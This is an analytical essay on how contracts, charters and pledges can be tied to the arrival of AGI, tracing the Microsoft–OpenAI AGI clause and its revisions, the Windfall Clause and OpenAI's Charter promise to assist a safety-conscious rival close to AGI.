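# Commitments tied to AGI when AI capability grows gradually and unevenly

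## What a commitment tied to AGI is made of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. The overview *AGI* by METR, a research group that tests AI models, traces an early definition to a 1997 paper on international security. According to the writer Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* on jasmi.news, the researchers Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term from 2002, and Goertzel wanted it partly to distinguish their goal from "narrow" systems that could do only one task.

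The term has since appeared in contracts, charters and pledges. OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, announced new terms with its investor Microsoft under which some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI. Such commitments name a future event and state what changes when it happens. They are easy to write but hard to apply, because AI skills have improved at different speeds and often gradually, and it is unclear on what day, if any, AGI arrives.

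### Why promise in advance

A firm can promise away a fortune cheaply while it is still unlikely to earn one. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI firms bind themselves to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. In their example a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes about $488 billion a year from then on. If the firm has a 1 percent chance of getting there, and discounts the future at 10 percent a year, they put the cost of the promise today at about $650 million, some 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (Discounting the same payments from 2060 back to 2019 gives closer to $1 billion, but the argument needs only the order of magnitude.)

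*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a longer report with the same title, added reasons that have less to do with price. People bargain better while circumstances are "calm" than after some have become much richer and others resentful. A firm that signs may also find it easier to recruit, and governments may be less inclined to tax it heavily or expropriate it.

Holden Karnofsky argues in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that people who disagree about when an AI capability will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. Those who think it will arrive soon expect the commitment to bring protection soon, while those who think it will arrive late or never expect the commitment to require little beyond some testing. Karnofsky was writing about specific dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon,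 but the reasoning also applies to AGI.

Another motive for tying a commitment to AGI is to stop a race. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A company can make that promise more easily before it knows who will be ahead.

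A commitment tied to AGI has a downside even if AGI never arrives. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that a contractual threshold changes both parties' incentives without changing the technology.

### The five parts

Suppose a model developer, Alder, gives a cloud company, Birch, the exclusive right to sell its models "until AGI". For that phrase to determine when the right ends, the firms have to settle five things.

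The trigger is the condition that puts the consequences into effect. Alder and Birch write that AGI exists once Alder has a system that can do most office work as well as a competent employee.

Nobody can watch a system do most office work, so the firms also need a measure, meaning evidence of whether the condition holds. They choose 500 tasks from 50 office occupations, have graders compare the system's work with employees' work without knowing which is which, and set the pass mark at 400 tasks. Such a measure only approximates the trigger. In Karnofsky's weapons example, the ideal experiment would test whether novices given an AI model could make and release a weapon. No one can responsibly run that experiment, so testers use safer laboratory tasks or written questions. A model may fail these tests only because the testers prompted it badly, or pass them because it memorised similar problems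 in training. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the duties begin when tests suggest the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

The judge decides whether the evidence is good enough. Alder gains from a yes, since it could then sell through Birch's rivals, and Birch gains from a no, so they might appoint three outside engineers as the judge. Under the 2025 Microsoft terms, OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify the declaration.

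The next part of the commitment is the consequence. Birch loses exclusivity, but the firms must still say whether it keeps an ordinary licence, whether that licence covers models built after AGI, and how much notice Birch gets.

Revision is the procedure for changing any of this. Alder and Birch agree to replace the test questions every two years, because questions leak and go stale, and to change other terms only by mutual consent. Parties can also remove the trigger altogether. OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Changing a contract requires the other party's consent, but a company can rewrite its own charter alone and may give outsiders no more than notice. For example, in *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), promised that the company would be transparent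 about when, how and why its operating principles change.

Suppose Alder's system passes 410 of the 500 tasks and fails only on projects that run for several weeks, the work Birch's customers pay most for. The score indicates that the system is AGI. Birch replies that a system that cannot carry out a month-long project cannot do most office work. Unless the contract makes the test score conclusive, the judge has to decide what the parties meant.

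### Three designs

The Alder licence has a single trigger: one yes-or-no condition on which everything turns.

Tiered thresholds are a series of such conditions, each with its own duties. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as Karnofsky described it in 2024, graded dangerous capabilities from "low" to "critical". The company could not release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards, or continue developing one that still rated "critical".

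A sliding obligation grows continuously with a measured quantity. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched one for the Windfall Clause, with rates that work like income-tax brackets. A firm would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product (the output of the whole world economy), 1 percent on the slice between 0.1 and 1 percent of world product, 20 percent on the slice between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that. A firm with profits equal to 2 percent of world product would owe 0.209 percent of world product (0.009 plus 0.2), which is about a tenth of its profits. The profit figures come from company accounts and the world product figures from a body such as the World Bank, so no one has to decide whether AGI exists.

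### The Charter's definition

OpenAI's Charter uses AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and a judge would have to interpret nearly every word of that definition.

"Highly autonomous" has no defined scale. It could mean working unaided for an hour or for a month, and a system that drafts a contract alone but needs a lawyer to check it may or may not qualify. "Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the typical worker or the best specialist.

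"Most" needs a unit, such as hours or wages. Suppose AI does better than people at tasks that fill 60 percent of paid hours but earn only 45 percent of wages. AGI has then arrived if "most" is measured in hours, but not if it is measured in wages. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, also find it unclear which tasks count and what "most" means. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and treats a claim of AGI as undefined until someone specifies the set of tasks it covers.

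"Economically valuable work" may or may not include physical work such as plumbing; METR limits its own working definition to non-physical work. What counts as economically valuable also changes over time. Once machines make a task cheap, its value falls and people shift to tasks that machines do not yet do, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*. So a system could meet the definition one year and fall short of it later without getting any worse.

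Differences in wording can move the expected date by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These forecasts are now dated, but the 69-year gap between two descriptions of much the same achievement is still a reason to word contracts carefully.

### Three things a definition can measure

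Most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, what it is like inside, or what it does to the economy. METR's working definition is of the first kind. It describes AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that take months. Parties can at least partly test for this kind of ability before a system goes on sale.

Goertzel's early definition of AGI included a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control. These describe a system's inner workings, which makes them much harder to use in a contract. Narayanan and Kapoor note that researchers have tried to infer humanlike internals from behaviour, as in the Turing test, but that systems keep passing such tests without having those internals.

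Economic definitions are based on a system's results rather than on the system itself. The two that METR lists are $100 billion in profits and world economic growth of 10 percent a year. An accountant can check a profit figure, which is an advantage over definitions that depend on arguments about minds. But profit also depends on prices, competitors and how fast customers adopt the product, so a company could reach the figure with a modest system and a strong market position, or miss it with a very capable system.

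Researchers disagree about how to classify the Charter's definition. Sarma and colleagues read it as a standard of measurable task performance. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a description of the state of the world, which no laboratory test of a system could establish. They argue, for example, that AI cannot outperform medical researchers at their job, whatever its abilities, if society does not let it run large experiments on people. Their reading is stronger if "work" means jobs as people actually do them, but the other reading holds up if the parties to a contract replace "work" with a fixed list of tasks. Parties who borrowed OpenAI's sentence would have to choose between the two meanings.

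### Smooth growth and even growth

People often confuse two questions about AI progress: whether capability grows gradually or in jumps, and whether it grows evenly, so that different skills reach human level at about the same time. Uneven capability, often called jaggedness, is easy to find. Sun observes that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the letters "r" in "strawberry", but either skill could have arrived gradually or suddenly.

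A toy case shows why the difference matters. Suppose an AI has ten skills, with human level at 100 points on each. The skills start at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and each gains 10 points a year, so growth is perfectly smooth but the levels are very uneven. The first skill reaches human level in year one and the last in year ten. A definition of AGI that requires most of the skills (six of ten) is met in year six, and one that requires all of them is met in year ten. Every skill gains the same 10 points in year six as in any other year.

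Suppose instead that all ten skills stand at 40 and a single training run lifts them all to 110. Growth is now even and abrupt, and both definitions are met on the same date, so a single trigger works well. In mixed cases, each skill jumps at a different time, producing many visible events but no obvious one to call AGI. Sarma and colleagues take seriously the possibility that jaggedness will persist as systems improve.

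### What a single trigger assumes

An "until AGI" clause assumes that AGI is an event people can observe. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, where an explosion showed clearly that the project had succeeded. They see no capability threshold of comparable significance in AI. Sun also rejects the nuclear comparison and expects AI's effects to come "in fits and starts".

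The parties must also agree on what counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the organisations building these systems have not converged on a definition, and that their definitions have different commercial and regulatory implications. When money depends on the answer, more evidence about a model may do little to help the parties agree. Sun guesses that some company will declare AGI, everyone will argue over whether it counts, and the outside world will look much as it did the day before.

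Finally, the event has to coincide with the change that the parties care about. OpenAI's Charter is about an unsafe race, and the Windfall Clause is about extreme concentrations of wealth. Either could come well before AGI or well after it. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities in hacking or biology may come before AGI under any definition. They also note that productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first use of electricity, though they caution that software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

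Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a declaration of AGI would have no practical implications for businesses or policymakers. Contracts are an exception, because the parties have agreed that the declaration will have an effect. Birch would lose its exclusive rights on the day the judges ruled, even if neither Alder's model nor its market had changed since the day before.

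## Contracts that turn on a declaration of AGI

The licence between Microsoft and OpenAI worked much like the one between Alder and Birch. From 2019 until April 2026, some of Microsoft's rights were to end once OpenAI reached AGI, and the companies rewrote the terms at least three times. They announced most versions in short summaries that leave out a good deal, and outsiders know of one version only through the press. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), published on the day the clause seemed to end, lists the public wording in chronological order.

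### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's investment in July 2019, it explained that increasingly powerful AI requires a lot of money for computing. OpenAI did not want to raise that money in the obvious way, by building a product, because doing so would change its focus. Instead, it chose to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The term "pre-AGI" made AGI the cutoff, so Microsoft could have technology from before AGI but not AGI itself.

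OpenAI gave no test in that announcement for telling the two apart, and its only public definition of AGI was the Charter's sentence about "most economically valuable work". OpenAI's own nonprofit board would decide whether the company had achieved AGI. If the board declared that it had, Microsoft's access to future technology would be restricted, according to Fortune (2025).

Willison goes further, writing that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become null and void. Microsoft would then lose even the models it already has, which it keeps on Fortune's account. The difference matters because Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own products. A licence for "pre-AGI" technology fits Fortune's account better, since models made before AGI would still count as pre-AGI after it arrives, but the wording of one announcement is not enough to establish what the contract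 provided.

The clause existed because an investor with a permanent commercial claim on AGI could interfere with OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI had also capped its early investors' returns. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine, quoted by Willison, joked about how the two terms might work together. In his scenario, OpenAI builds a superintelligence, its board writes the investors a cheque for their capped return and says "bye", and the investors have no legal recourse because they agreed to it. The actual design was much like this, with Microsoft financing the research for a limited return and a nonprofit deciding what to do with AGI.

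The weak point was that one party's board decided when the other party's rights ended. The board could declare AGI early if it wanted to be free of Microsoft, or delay the declaration for years if it depended on Microsoft's money and computers. Either decision was easy to defend because capability was uneven. Each new model was better than people at some work and much worse at other work, and the board could cite whichever supported its decision.

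### One hundred billion dollars

In 2023 the companies reportedly replaced the board's judgement with a profit threshold. Under an undisclosed agreement, AGI would exist only once OpenAI had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could claim. Documents that OpenAI had given to investors put those profits at about $100 billion. The Information reported the agreement from these documents in December 2024, and Willison quotes TechCrunch's summary of the story.

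The figure makes sense as a term in this contract, even though it looks arbitrary as a definition of intelligence, because it was the most the early investors could ever receive. If OpenAI could not reach AGI until it was able to earn that much, Microsoft could not lose its licence before OpenAI could pay it in full. The AGI clause therefore worked much like the repayment date of a loan. This removed much of the vagueness and much of the risk that the board would declare AGI just to get out of the deal.

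The reported wording still requires someone to make a judgment, because it refers to the *ability* to generate profits rather than profits already generated. Suppose a new model earns $5 billion in profit a year. It would need 20 years to reach $100 billion, and customers would have abandoned it long before then. Whether it has the "ability" on its first day depends on how many years count and what one assumes about competitors. The reported wording doesn't specify who would make that forecast.

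The reported 2023 definition also disconnected the clause from its purpose, which was to keep AGI out of Microsoft's licence under the 2019 deal. Suppose OpenAI had a system that did most office work better than people, but rivals had similar systems and competition kept everyone's profits low. The system could well be AGI under the Charter's definition but would not be under the 2023 one, so Microsoft could go on selling it.

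### Musk's request for a ruling on GPT-4

In February 2024 Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and helped fund it in its early years, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in a California state court. Among other things, he asked the court to enforce the clause by finding that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence.

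Some of his best evidence came from Microsoft, whose researchers had written in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early but still incomplete version of an AGI system. That description would be hard to use in court because it places GPT-4 partway along a gradual path, and the judge would have had to decide whether or not GPT-4 was AGI.

If The Information's later report is right, Musk was also arguing over the wrong definition of AGI. He based his case on what GPT-4 could do, but by the time he sued, the contract already defined AGI by profit. A court applying it would have had to decide whether GPT-4 could earn about $100 billion. The public did not learn of that definition until ten months after he filed.

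Musk also was not a party to the licence between OpenAI and Microsoft, and neither company claimed that GPT-4 was AGI. He withdrew the suit in June 2024, shortly before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so the court never ruled on whether GPT-4 qualified. He sued again that August, this time in federal court, in a broader case about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins.

### Bargaining in the shadow of a declaration

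By the summer of 2025, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. That August, Fortune wrote that Microsoft was reportedly pushing to remove the clause and had considered walking away from the deal.

That is hard to reconcile with the $100 billion definition. If AGI was defined by a very large profit, the board had little room to declare it early, and Microsoft had little to fear. Perhaps the contract used more than one test, with a board declaration ending some rights and the profit figure ending others. Or Microsoft may have doubted that the definition would hold up in a dispute. The press reports are not consistent enough to tell.

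Whatever the exact terms, OpenAI and Microsoft could each hurt the other. OpenAI wanted to become a for-profit company, and Microsoft could withhold its agreement to the new structure, while OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI. Economists call this kind of leverage hold-up. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that follows Microsoft, the two companies amended their partnership late that year to allow OpenAI's change.

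A threat of this kind lowers the value of a licence even if no one carries it out. Suppose Birch's licence is worth $20 billion, and Birch sees a 15 percent chance that Alder's board will declare AGI before the licence runs out. Birch's expected loss is $3 billion, so it would pay up to about that much to remove the clause, even if both firms privately agree that Alder's models are nowhere near AGI.

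The clause may also have affected OpenAI's research. Fortune cites a Wired report about an internal debate at OpenAI over whether to publish a paper on measuring AI progress, amid concern that it could complicate the company's ability to declare that it had achieved AGI. If OpenAI published a scale that rated its current models low, Microsoft could use that scale to dispute a later declaration. The clause therefore gave OpenAI a reason not to publish a good measure of AGI, even though the contract badly needed one.

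### The October 2025 terms

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. This protected Microsoft from a declaration made to escape the contract. It did not address the possibility that OpenAI would never declare AGI, because under the announced terms the panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI did so. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts or what standard the panel would apply. Any panel would also face the separate and harder problem of judging a system with very uneven skills.

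The companies also changed which parts of the deal would end with AGI. Under the 2019 design, AGI would put the technology out of Microsoft's reach. Under the new terms, as OpenAI described them, Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, and would cover models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would last until AGI. The exclusive rights included the rule that customers could reach OpenAI's models through an API (a connection for other companies' software) only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

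Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. "Research" meant the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. It did not include the models' architecture, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or the code for running and fine-tuning them, and Microsoft would keep its rights to all of these. After a verified declaration, Microsoft could have kept selling and adapting OpenAI's models, but it would have lost access to the methods for making the next ones.

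This made a declaration much less of a threat to Microsoft. Microsoft also received about 27 percent of OpenAI's new for-profit company in the accompanying reorganisation, a stake worth about $135 billion, so as a shareholder it would recover part of anything it lost as a business partner. For example, if a declaration ended payments to Microsoft of $10 billion a year and OpenAI kept the money, Microsoft's share of the gain would be worth about $2.7 billion before tax. Microsoft would still be about $7.3 billion a year worse off, which would give it good reason to dispute the declaration before a panel.

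Another part of the agreement used compute thresholds instead of a panel. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models would be subject to these limits on the amount of computation used for training. The thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, and the companies did not publish the figures. Compute is only a rough guide to how close a model is to AGI, but engineers can count it during training, and neither company has to wait for experts to agree about what the finished model can do.

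The 2025 terms gave up most of the original purpose of the 2019 terms, which was to make Microsoft's licence stop at AGI. Microsoft now had a licence to AGI itself for up to seven years, on condition of guardrails that the announcement did not describe. Reaching AGI still affected the contract, but mostly its commercial terms: who else could sell the models and how long OpenAI had to share its revenue.

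### February 2026 and Amazon's condition

On 27 February 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it, had not changed. They did not say what the definition was. Willison's chronology places the reported $100 billion definition before the expert panel, which followed in October 2025, but nothing public connects the two. The panel may have been meant to apply that profit test or something closer to the Charter's definition.

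The profit test may not have survived unchanged. Its threshold was the largest sum that the early investors could claim, and that maximum came from OpenAI's old system of capped returns. Ordinary shares have no such cap. If Microsoft's new stake had none either, the companies would have needed at least to write in a fixed figure for the test to have a threshold.

The statement came as Amazon, Microsoft's largest rival in cloud computing, was planning to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft.

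Part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI reportedly depended on AGI too. According to press reports in early 2026, Amazon would invest $15 billion up front and the other $35 billion only if OpenAI either reached AGI or listed its shares on a stock exchange. Neither company's announcements give the exact wording of this condition or its test for AGI.

If the reports are right, AGI would have required Amazon to pay more money, whereas under the Microsoft clause it meant that Microsoft lost rights. Both companies therefore had reason to dispute a declaration, while OpenAI stood to gain from one under either contract. Amazon's condition was more workable, however, because a share listing could also satisfy it. A listing happens on a known day, so the parties could settle the payment without agreeing on whether AGI existed.

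### The April 2026 terms

In April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the main AGI conditions with dates. The table compares the terms OpenAI announced then with those from six months earlier.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell its models | API on Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud; products normally ship first on Azure |
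| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Compute limits on Microsoft's AGI work | Apply until someone declares AGI | Not mentioned |

The news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* says that OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, up to a cap that the companies did not disclose. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

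Compared with the October terms, the April terms favor Microsoft if AGI comes early and OpenAI if it comes late. As a rough illustration, if OpenAI's revenue stayed at $40 billion a year, a 20 percent share would be $8 billion a year, ignoring the cap and the timing of payments. If a panel had verified AGI at the end of 2027, the October terms would have ended the payments then. The April terms continue them for three more years, giving Microsoft another $24 billion. If the panel had not verified AGI until the end of 2033, the April terms would instead save OpenAI the payments for 2031 to 2033, also $24 billion.

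The new agreement made the revenue share easier for both companies to forecast, and OpenAI gave "greater predictability" as an aim. Predictability would matter even more to a company that wanted to list its shares. Before April, anyone valuing OpenAI had to guess when a panel would verify AGI, under a definition the public had never seen, to estimate how long a fifth of OpenAI's revenue would go to Microsoft. Now they need to know only the end date and the size of the cap.

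Observers quickly concluded that the AGI clause was gone. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both inferred this from the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison found The Verge saying the same. But that phrase applies only to the revenue payments. Exclusivity ended outright, so AGI could no longer affect it. The announcement doesn't mention the research rights or the compute limits, though, and either could in principle still have depended on a declaration. The best evidence that the whole clause was gone came from OpenAI's president a little over four months later.

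### Who could have defended the purpose

A fixed date is a good solution for a contract between two companies but a poor substitute for a rule about AGI, because it has nothing to do with whether it is safe, or good for the public, for Microsoft to have the technology. If a system that everyone accepts as AGI arrives in 2027, Microsoft will have a licence to it for about five years. If AGI arrives in 2033, the licence to models and products will already have expired.

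How much was lost depends on how much protection the original clause gave. It kept AGI out of Microsoft's licence, but it did not stop OpenAI from selling AGI itself or signing a new contract with Microsoft the next day. It only let OpenAI's board decide afresh, without an investor already holding rights. That was still useful, because a board with a real choice about a powerful system is in a stronger position than one whose largest partner has a licence through 2032.

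The clause was meant to benefit humanity, but it was weak because only OpenAI and Microsoft were parties to the contract. Whenever it got in the way of money or a reorganisation, they could agree to trade it away, and they did so piece by piece. Musk was the only outsider who asked a court to apply it, and he withdrew. Unlike the Charter's promise to stop competing, which OpenAI could change alone, the clause could be changed only with Microsoft's consent. This was little protection, because Microsoft was the company that most wanted the clause gone.

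### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A Washington Post report quoted him as saying "I think we're there" (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

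Reporters also asked whether this was a formal declaration of AGI. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes Brockman's answer from a report by Frederic Lardinois of The New Stack. Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He had already described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing".

Under the October 2025 terms, Brockman's personal opinion at the same briefing would probably not have counted as a declaration by OpenAI, but Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know at once whether one was coming. A formal declaration would have gone to the panel, with more than four years of revenue payments at stake even counting only to 2030. In September 2026 he could give his opinion at a product launch and let the audience draw its own conclusions. Siegler thinks AGI has become a marketing term and that using it as one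 has no downside.

Altman had been more wary of the word. In August 2025, when the clause was still in force, Fortune remarked on his retreat from talk of AGI and found it striking because his company had raised billions on the idea. Siegler observes that at the Astra launch both men spoke of AGI's arrival as a moment that people might recognise only in hindsight. That may be a sensible way to talk about gradual progress, but under a contract Birch has to know, on the day a customer signs with someone else, whether its exclusive rights still exist.

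*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but now said it had come in bits and pieces. This is the clearest statement of the difficulty from inside the company. He made it on the day OpenAI announced that Astra had scored 98.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which is meant to test reasoning about unfamiliar situations, compared with 7.8 percent for the company's previous best model. Even with that result, he did not name a single moment when AGI began.

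The journalists who covered the launch also disagreed about what he was claiming, and gave three different versions of OpenAI's definition of AGI. Constantin defines it as systems generally smarter than humans. Forlini recalls a definition that requires a system to do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as people. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* quotes the Charter, which requires only *most* such work. A model could easily meet one of these definitions and fail another.

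TechRepublic also noticed that OpenAI had left GDPval results out of its launch materials. GDPval is the company's own benchmark of economically valuable work, and about the closest thing it has to a test of the Charter's definition. The omission does not show that Astra would have done badly. But the public case for AGI rested on a collection of specialised tests, and an expert panel would presumably have asked for the GDPval results before verifying anything.

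A different threshold did affect Astra's release. OpenAI rated the model "critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to reach that level. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach the threshold, and limited access to its strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The rating covered one kind of ability, and OpenAI had decided beforehand that reaching the threshold would have consequences.

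Amazon's investment may be the exception to Brockman's remark that AGI no longer triggers anything. Siegler links the remark to OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft, and the April 2026 terms changed only that agreement. The public record does not show whether Amazon has paid the conditional $35 billion or whether the two companies have dropped the condition. If the condition still stands as the press described it, OpenAI could meet it by listing its shares or by persuading Amazon that Astra is AGI, which has been described as a "gray, fuzzy thing".

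## Charters and pledges that wait for AGI or superintelligence

Microsoft and Amazon have contracts with OpenAI, so either could go to court over a broken promise about AGI. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful rival close to AGI, but that promise has no counterparty who could sue. The Charter states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and a fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, but it names nobody who could enforce that duty on humanity's behalf.

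### What the clause requires

OpenAI's duty begins when a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI would have to judge whether a competitor meets each part of that description.

The term "value-aligned" does not specify whose values count. They are probably OpenAI's own, since the Charter states that AGI should benefit everyone and should not "unduly concentrate power". On that reading, a careful government laboratory that wanted AGI for military advantage would not qualify. It is less clear whether a company that planned to sell AGI to anyone who could pay would qualify, partly because OpenAI sells its own models.

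"Safety-conscious" describes an attitude, so a project could qualify without knowing how to make AGI safe. That is probably the right standard, because the clause is meant to leave time for safety work, and a project that had already finished that work would need less help.

The words "before we do" in OpenAI's charter could mean that a rival comes close to AGI before OpenAI has built it, or that the rival is ahead of OpenAI. If a rival has a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 70 percent chance, the clause applies only under the first reading. OpenAI probably meant the second, since it would be odd for the leader to drop out and help the runner-up. But then the clause places no limit on OpenAI while it leads, however reckless the race becomes.

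The Charter is equally vague about what OpenAI would then have to do. To "stop competing" might mean only ending the training of new models, or it might also mean withdrawing ChatGPT. "Assisting" could mean anything from lending a few researchers to handing over data centres. OpenAI left these details to "case-by-case agreements", so the rival would have to consent too. Competition regulators may also object if one large company agrees to stop competing with another. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", on the grounds that advocacy alone would achieve too little. Anyone inside the company who opposed standing down could quote that passage.

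### A forecast as the trigger

OpenAI's example of a "typical triggering condition" was "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Unlike the AGI clause in the Microsoft contract, which depended on whether AGI existed, this condition depends on how likely AGI is to be built soon, so it should take effect while AGI is still some way off. That suits its purpose, because a promise to avoid a final race has to take effect before the race ends.

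Acting early sometimes means acting unnecessarily. If well-calibrated forecasters put the chance of AGI within two years at 51 percent on a hundred separate occasions, AGI will fail to arrive in that time on about 49 of them. OpenAI was therefore offering to stop competing with a project that might well miss the two-year mark. The offer was generous for a small nonprofit laboratory in 2018, and it would be far more expensive for a company that owes Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030.

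The Charter does not specify who should forecast whether a competitor has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. By default OpenAI would make that forecast, even though the competitor's best work is secret and a positive forecast would end OpenAI's own programme. Even an agreed forecast might not trigger the commitment, because the two-year test is only an example of what a typical condition "might be".

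Gradual progress makes the choice of forecaster matter more. OpenAI's estimate of a rival's chances might be 44 percent in January, 47 in April, 49 in July and 52 in October, without anything in particular happening in October. No forecaster can really tell 49 percent from 52, and few executives would wind down a company over the difference.

### Would it apply in late 2026?

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, is the obvious candidate. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as founded on the idea of putting safety and the public good first, but says those principles are giving way to a fight for market share. According to Fortune (2026), the two companies have at times run safety evaluations of each other's models before release, which OpenAI would have little reason to do with a laboratory it thought indifferent to safety. But Fortune also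 reports that Altman called an Anthropic advertising campaign "clearly dishonest" and accused the company of "doublespeak". If OpenAI's leaders decide who is value-aligned, such quarrels could determine whether Anthropic qualifies.

Anthropic's staff disagree about how responsibly it behaves. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), supported him but thought the company was "trying its best" without yet having a plan for superintelligence. Hubinger's description fits a safety-conscious project in the ordinary sense of the words, and a stricter reading would exclude every laboratory. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub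 Pachocki, wrote that month that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

It is harder to say who is closest to AGI, because the lead keeps changing. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*, reports that OpenAI claimed to have overtaken Anthropic when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That claim implies that Anthropic had been ahead. Google briefly topped the rankings in 2025, but by August 2026 its best released model trailed those of at least five other developers, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*. The Charter offers no alternative to leaderboards for measuring closeness to AGI, though OpenAI could fairly reply that leaderboards do not measure it and that no company should shut down over a ranking that may reverse by spring.

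Public forecasts don't settle whether the clause applies either. In November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls minimal AGI before 2028 at 65 percent, which is better than even and well within two years. But that figure covers the whole field, and the Charter's example is about a single project. Suppose there are four leading developers. If only one can get there in time and all are equally likely to do so, each has a chance of about 16 percent and the clause applies to none. If they would all get there within months of each other, each has a chance near 65 percent and the clause might apply to any of them. Forecasters would need to estimate the chances of named companies, and few companies would welcome that.

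At the Astra launch, Brockman said he thought OpenAI had reached AGI. If he is right, the clause can no longer apply, because no rival can now come close to AGI "before" OpenAI. It would also follow that from September 2024 onward AGI was less than two years away, at least for OpenAI. A rival that was level with OpenAI or ahead of it during those two years might then have met the condition without anyone declaring it. This doesn't prove that the condition was met, since AGI may have looked unlikely beforehand even if it then arrived. But the whole period in which the promise was supposed to operate could pass unnoticed.

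There is no public record of OpenAI applying the clause to any project or announcing that it had assessed one. The company has not openly renounced the promise either. In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause, along with the cap on investors' returns, among the features meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

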